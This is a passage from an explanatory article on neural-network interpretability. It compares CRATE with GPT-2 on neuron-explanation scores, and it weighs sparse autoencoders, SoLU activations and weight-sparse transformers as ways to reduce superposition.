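Bai and Ma used three versions of this test. The two from OpenAI use passages of 64 tokens. "Random-only" makes predictions for random passages, and "top-and-random" adds passages that activate the neuron strongly. Anthropic's version uses passages of at most 8 tokens, chosen to cover many levels of activation. The table gives the average scores over layers, with CRATE first and GPT-2 second:

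| Layers | Top-and-random | Random-only | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

CRATE did better than GPT-2 at every depth greater than one layer. With one layer, GPT-2 did better on all three tests. Bai and Ma report a relative improvement of up to 103%, based on scores of 6.36 for CRATE and 3.14 for GPT-2 on the random-only test at 6 layers. The relative gap is larger at 2 and 3 layers, but at 12 layers CRATE's lead almost disappears on the other two tests.

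All of these scores are low, since a score of 9 means a correlation of 0.09. Some individual neurons scored much higher. One in the 3-layer CRATE, which responded to the word "overexpression" in biology papers, scored 44. The low averages may be partly due to the small models used for scoring. In a separate check, replacing LLaMA-2-7B with the 70-billion-parameter version raised the 1-layer GPT-2's score from 9.0 to 13.4.

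CRATE also predicts text less well than GPT-2. With 3 layers, its loss was 3.46 nats, compared with 3.11 for GPT-2, and even the 2-layer GPT-2 reached 3.23. CRATE's neurons may therefore be easier to explain simply because it is a weaker model. Bai and Ma argue against this by comparing CRATE models with each other. A CRATE model halfway through training had lower interpretability scores than the finished one, and the 2-layer CRATE beat the 1-layer CRATE on both loss and interpretability.

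These comparisons don't settle the matter, because they don't show how a GPT-2 of the same depth would score if it predicted text only as well as CRATE. The only GPT-2 in the study that predicts text worse than the 3-layer CRATE is the 1-layer model, and its neurons scored about as well as CRATE's on the OpenAI tests and better on Anthropic's. That could be a peculiarity of one-layer models. A fairer test would be to stop training a 3-layer GPT-2 when it reaches CRATE's loss and then compare the two models' neuron scores.

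The number of parameters is a less likely explanation. The 12-layer CRATE scored higher than the 6-layer GPT-2 on all three tests, though both have about 81 million parameters. CRATE's higher scores also don't come from having fewer active neurons, because its codes were denser than GPT-2's hidden activations. Bai and Ma attribute this density to the code having to carry the whole representation. GPT-2's feedforward block only adds to a token vector that is already dense.

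### Adding an SAE to each model

Bai and Ma also trained SAEs on the 1-, 2- and 3-layer GPT-2 models, with up to 16 atoms per neuron. On Anthropic's short passages, the SAEs scored higher for interpretability than CRATE, averaging about 16.7 against 11.1 over the six layers of these models. CRATE generally scored higher on the longer passages. For the 3-layer models, it averaged 9.1 on top-and-random and 8.4 on random-only, compared with 6.4 and 2.2 for the SAEs.

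The choice of test matters so much because nearly 99% of the SAE activations were zero. Five random passages of 64 tokens contain 320 tokens, so an atom active on 1% of tokens fires about three times. Even a good explanation can easily miss those few activations, which makes the correlation low. Anthropic's test includes more passages where the atom is active, which favours sparse features. Neither test is a neutral way to compare SAEs with CRATE.

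Bai and Ma also trained SAEs on CRATE itself. If every entry of CRATE's code already stood for one feature, an SAE would have little left to separate. Yet the SAEs raised CRATE's scores on Anthropic's test by a total of 34.8 points over six layers, or 5.8 per layer, compared with 38.1 points, or 6.4 per layer, for GPT-2. Bai and Ma take the smaller gain as a sign that CRATE's representation is closer to optimal. But once both models had SAEs, their average scores were almost the same, about 16.9 for CRATE and 16.7 for GPT-2, so CRATE's initial advantage had nearly vanished.

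This suggests that many of CRATE's neurons still mix several features. That would be unsurprising, because the small models have only 512 code entries per layer and English text surely has more than 512 features worth representing. However, SAEs could also raise the score just by making activations sparser. On top-and-random, which favours sparse activations less, adding SAEs lowered CRATE's total by 10.2 points and raised GPT-2's by 6.5. Training SAEs with fixed random atoms on both models, as Korznikov and colleagues did for larger language models, would help separate the two explanations.

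In the same experiments, replacing the activations of one layer in the 3-layer GPT-2 with the SAE's approximation raised the loss from 3.11 to between 3.29 and 3.39, which is still below CRATE's 3.46 without an SAE. Avoiding approximation error is therefore not much of an advantage if the alternative model is worse by a larger amount. For 1-layer models the order is reversed, with a loss of 4.35 for GPT-2 with an SAE and 4.06 for CRATE. Replacing all layers at once would presumably also raise GPT-2's loss further.

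Training an SAE for one layer with 3,072 neurons took about a day on one A100 graphics processor, while training the 12-layer CRATE took about four days on 32 smaller A5000 processors. Anyone who needs a new model would have to train one either way, but for an existing model, training SAEs takes much less compute.

CRATE has a clearer advantage in steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by setting activations by hand. Setting an entry of CRATE's code changes only that entry, while replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction also introduces errors unrelated to the edit. Adding a multiple of the SAE's atom to the original activation avoids these errors, but the edit will still affect other things if the atom doesn't match the feature well.

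### Objects in CRATE's attention maps

In image models, the best-known evidence that CRATE's design makes a network easier to interpret comes from object segmentation, the task of marking which parts of an image belong to an object. Yu, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, trained CRATE only to classify whole images, then examined in the second-to-last layer how strongly the classification token attended to each image patch. In some heads, the high-attention patches traced the outline of the main object.

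To measure this, they turned the attention maps into masks and compared them with human-drawn ones on the PASCAL VOC12 dataset. The score is the area both masks cover divided by the area at least one covers, averaged and multiplied by 100. For each model, they used the attention head that segmented best.

| Model and training | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE, image labels | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Standard vision transformer, image labels | 14.1 | 19.2 |
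| Standard vision transformer, DINO | 27.0 | 27.3 |

CRATE clearly beat the standard transformer trained in the same way, but not the one trained with DINO, which uses no labels. The order was the same in a second test on the COCO dataset, which used the token representations instead of the attention maps. All the scores in that test were very low, with an average precision for segmentation of at most 1.0 out of 100 for CRATE and 1.8 for DINO.

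A further experiment replaced the two halves of the small model separately. Using CRATE's attention alone raised the score from the standard transformer's 14.1 to 22.0, and using its sparsifying step alone raised it to 18.4. So most of the improvement on this measure comes from attention rather than from the step meant to align features with neurons. A plausible reason is that CRATE uses the same matrix for queries and keys. Each token then attends most to those similar to it in the head's subspace, and patches of one object often look similar.

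Some heads seemed to specialise in parts of animals. In one set of examples, four heads responded to legs, bodies, faces and ears across different images. This fits the idea that each head's subspace represents a different part of the data, although Yu and colleagues chose these heads by inspecting them.

An attention map shows which parts of an image a head attends to, but not how many features the head's subspace holds or whether they lie on neuron axes. A head that attends to legs might represent dog legs, horse legs and table legs along heavily overlapping directions, and its attention map could still outline them well. The DINO results also show that a network can segment objects without CRATE's architecture. Segmentation is therefore evidence of useful structure in the attention heads, but only weak evidence about superposition.

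### SoLU: readable neurons and hidden features

An earlier attempt changed only the nonlinearity. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in a transformer's feedforward blocks with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x),$$

where the product multiplies matching entries. The softmax makes neurons compete. A vector with one large entry, such as $(4,0,0,0)$, comes out almost unchanged, but $(1,1,1,1)$ shrinks to a quarter of its size. This should encourage the network to put each feature on one neuron instead of spreading it over many.

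SoLU worked, but models that used it performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. The Anthropic researchers found that if they added a layer normalisation after the SoLU, models with up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary ones.

To test whether the neurons were easier to understand, human evaluators spent a minute or two on each of 60 neurons per model without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers. That smaller increase amounts to about five neurons and could well be due to chance.

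The extra normalisation has a side effect. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries and then rescales the result to a standard size, so it can undo the suppression. Take these two inputs, ignoring the normalisation's learned parameters:

| Input | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

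Just after SoLU, the neurons are only weakly active in the second case, but the next step of the computation receives the same vector in both cases. A feature spread over several neurons can therefore look unimportant there and still have a large effect.

Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that responded to "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples by hand and found that many more of the weak activations were unrelated to these words after the normalisation than before it. This was an informal check of a single neuron, and the person sorting knew which examples were which. They nevertheless concluded that SoLU had probably made some features easier to read and hidden others, but considered it an improvement overall.

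They later became more doubtful about the evaluation itself. A neuron's strong activations can all have one meaning even if its weaker ones have many, especially when the architecture encourages this. Bai and Ma's random-only test avoids part of this problem because it doesn't select passages by how strongly they activate the neuron.

### Sparse weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections between neurons instead. At OpenAI, they trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also limited activations, though much less strictly, allowing about one in four to be nonzero in most places in the network.

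They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of neurons and other components that can perform the task when everything else stays fixed at its average activation. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in a dense model with the same loss on its training data.

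The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early feedforward layer produces two signals, one that marks any opening quotation mark and one that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to choose the matching closing mark.

The best evidence that such explanations are right comes from a circuit for nested lists. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all earlier tokens, and classifies a list as nested if the average is high enough. The average should fall as the list gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This prediction was about the complete model, so its success doesn't depend on how they extracted the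 circuit.

In other circuits, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things, especially in harder tasks. Some nodes also need more than an on-or-off description. For instance, one channel in the bracket circuit varies in strength with the depth of nesting.

The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large blocks of numbers at once, and they can't skip whole blocks when the zeros are scattered. Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones or to reach frontier capability. They also found it hard to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

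Follow-up work in 2026 has supported some of these results and questioned others. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that researchers can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, unlike in dense models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits from a natural-language model with sparse neurons. Of 15 further examples, 14 needed at most 50 neurons to reach a faithfulness score of 0.95, and the median was 12. In one circuit, strongly suppressing a neuron for hunger made "eat" much less likely as the next word.

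However, in the post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori reproduced the main results of Gao and colleagues and found evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's real computations. This could happen because fixing most of a network at its average activations puts it in a state it never reaches in normal use. The search for a small circuit might then find one that works only in that state.

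Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their test was weaker than the strictest one, which replaces the activations of supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from other inputs, but they argued that unusual states should harm performance more often than help it. They also showed that removing a circuit from the full model badly damages performance on its task. This shows that the circuit's parts are needed, but not that they work as the circuit diagram suggests.

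### Explaining a model that already exists

Some methods try to combine the two approaches. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. A bridge resembles an SAE that uses the sparse model's activations as the strengths of its atoms, so it reintroduces approximation error. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second example, involving colons and line breaks in code, worked less well. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

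*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) starts with a finished model and trains it further until its attention becomes sparse. This avoids training from scratch, but it changes the model. In GPT-2, the attention patterns important for two tasks matched those of the original only to a limited degree, though more than expected by chance. The paper describes this as intended, because the aim is to reorganise the computation. Anyone who wants to know how the original model works would still have to study it.

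Ordinary neurons may also be more useful than people had assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that feedforward neurons form as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE atoms do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. Using neurons requires no extra training, but a small circuit can still consist of polysemantic neurons.

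### Does a penalty remove superposition or move it?

A common objection to building interpretability in is that the network will satisfy the training penalty without giving up superposition. Some penalties make this very easy. A network can lower an $\ell^1$ penalty on its activations just by shrinking them and enlarging the next layer's weights. Dictionary learning prevents the equivalent rescaling by fixing the length of the atoms. SoLU's extra normalisation allows a similar workaround, since it restores the size of activations that SoLU has shrunk.

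In Bai and Ma's CRATE, some of the superposition is visible in the architecture. If each of the 3,072 entries of the code represents a feature, the layer's 768-dimensional output vector for each token has to represent all of them. This is less of a problem than superposition in an ordinary network, because the dictionary gives the direction of each entry. But the next attention step reads the shorter vector, so it is still subject to interference. The gains from SAEs suggest that the code itself may also contain superposition.

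Limits on the number of nonzero weights are harder to get around, because rescaling can't turn a nonzero weight into zero. In a post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao argues that sparse weights are a straightforward way to rule out interference weights, which are connections that have no useful function and exist only because features share dimensions. The argument is convincing for most connections, since so few are left. But a remaining neuron can still have two meanings, and Gao and colleagues found such neurons.

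Their own analysis also shows how easily a researcher can hide superposition by accident. To simplify the bracket circuit, they removed an attention layer that seemed to repeat the work of an earlier one, and scaled up the earlier layer's signal to compensate. This would have concealed any other feature the later layer carried. To check for this, they replaced the later layer's contribution with a multiple of the earlier layer's in the whole model. The loss rose by 0.0007 nats, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution, so most of the contribution was redundant.

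Loss of performance is another clue to whether a method has removed superposition. If superposition helps a network, removing it should hurt performance, so a method that makes neurons readable without hurting performance may just have moved the superposition elsewhere. SoLU fits this pattern well, because the normalisation that restored its performance also let hidden features through. Elhage and colleagues consider this circumstantial evidence for the superposition hypothesis, but the normalisation may also have made training easier, which was their original reason for adding it. A loss of performance does not prove that superposition has gone, either. CRATE predicts text less well, but its smaller number of parameters or more restricted form of attention could explain this.

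Making a network wider can also reduce superposition. When Gao and colleagues widened their models but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both the loss and the circuits improved. They suggest that much wider models might eliminate the remaining polysemantic nodes. Their models are only a few thousand neurons wide, whereas large SAEs have millions of atoms.
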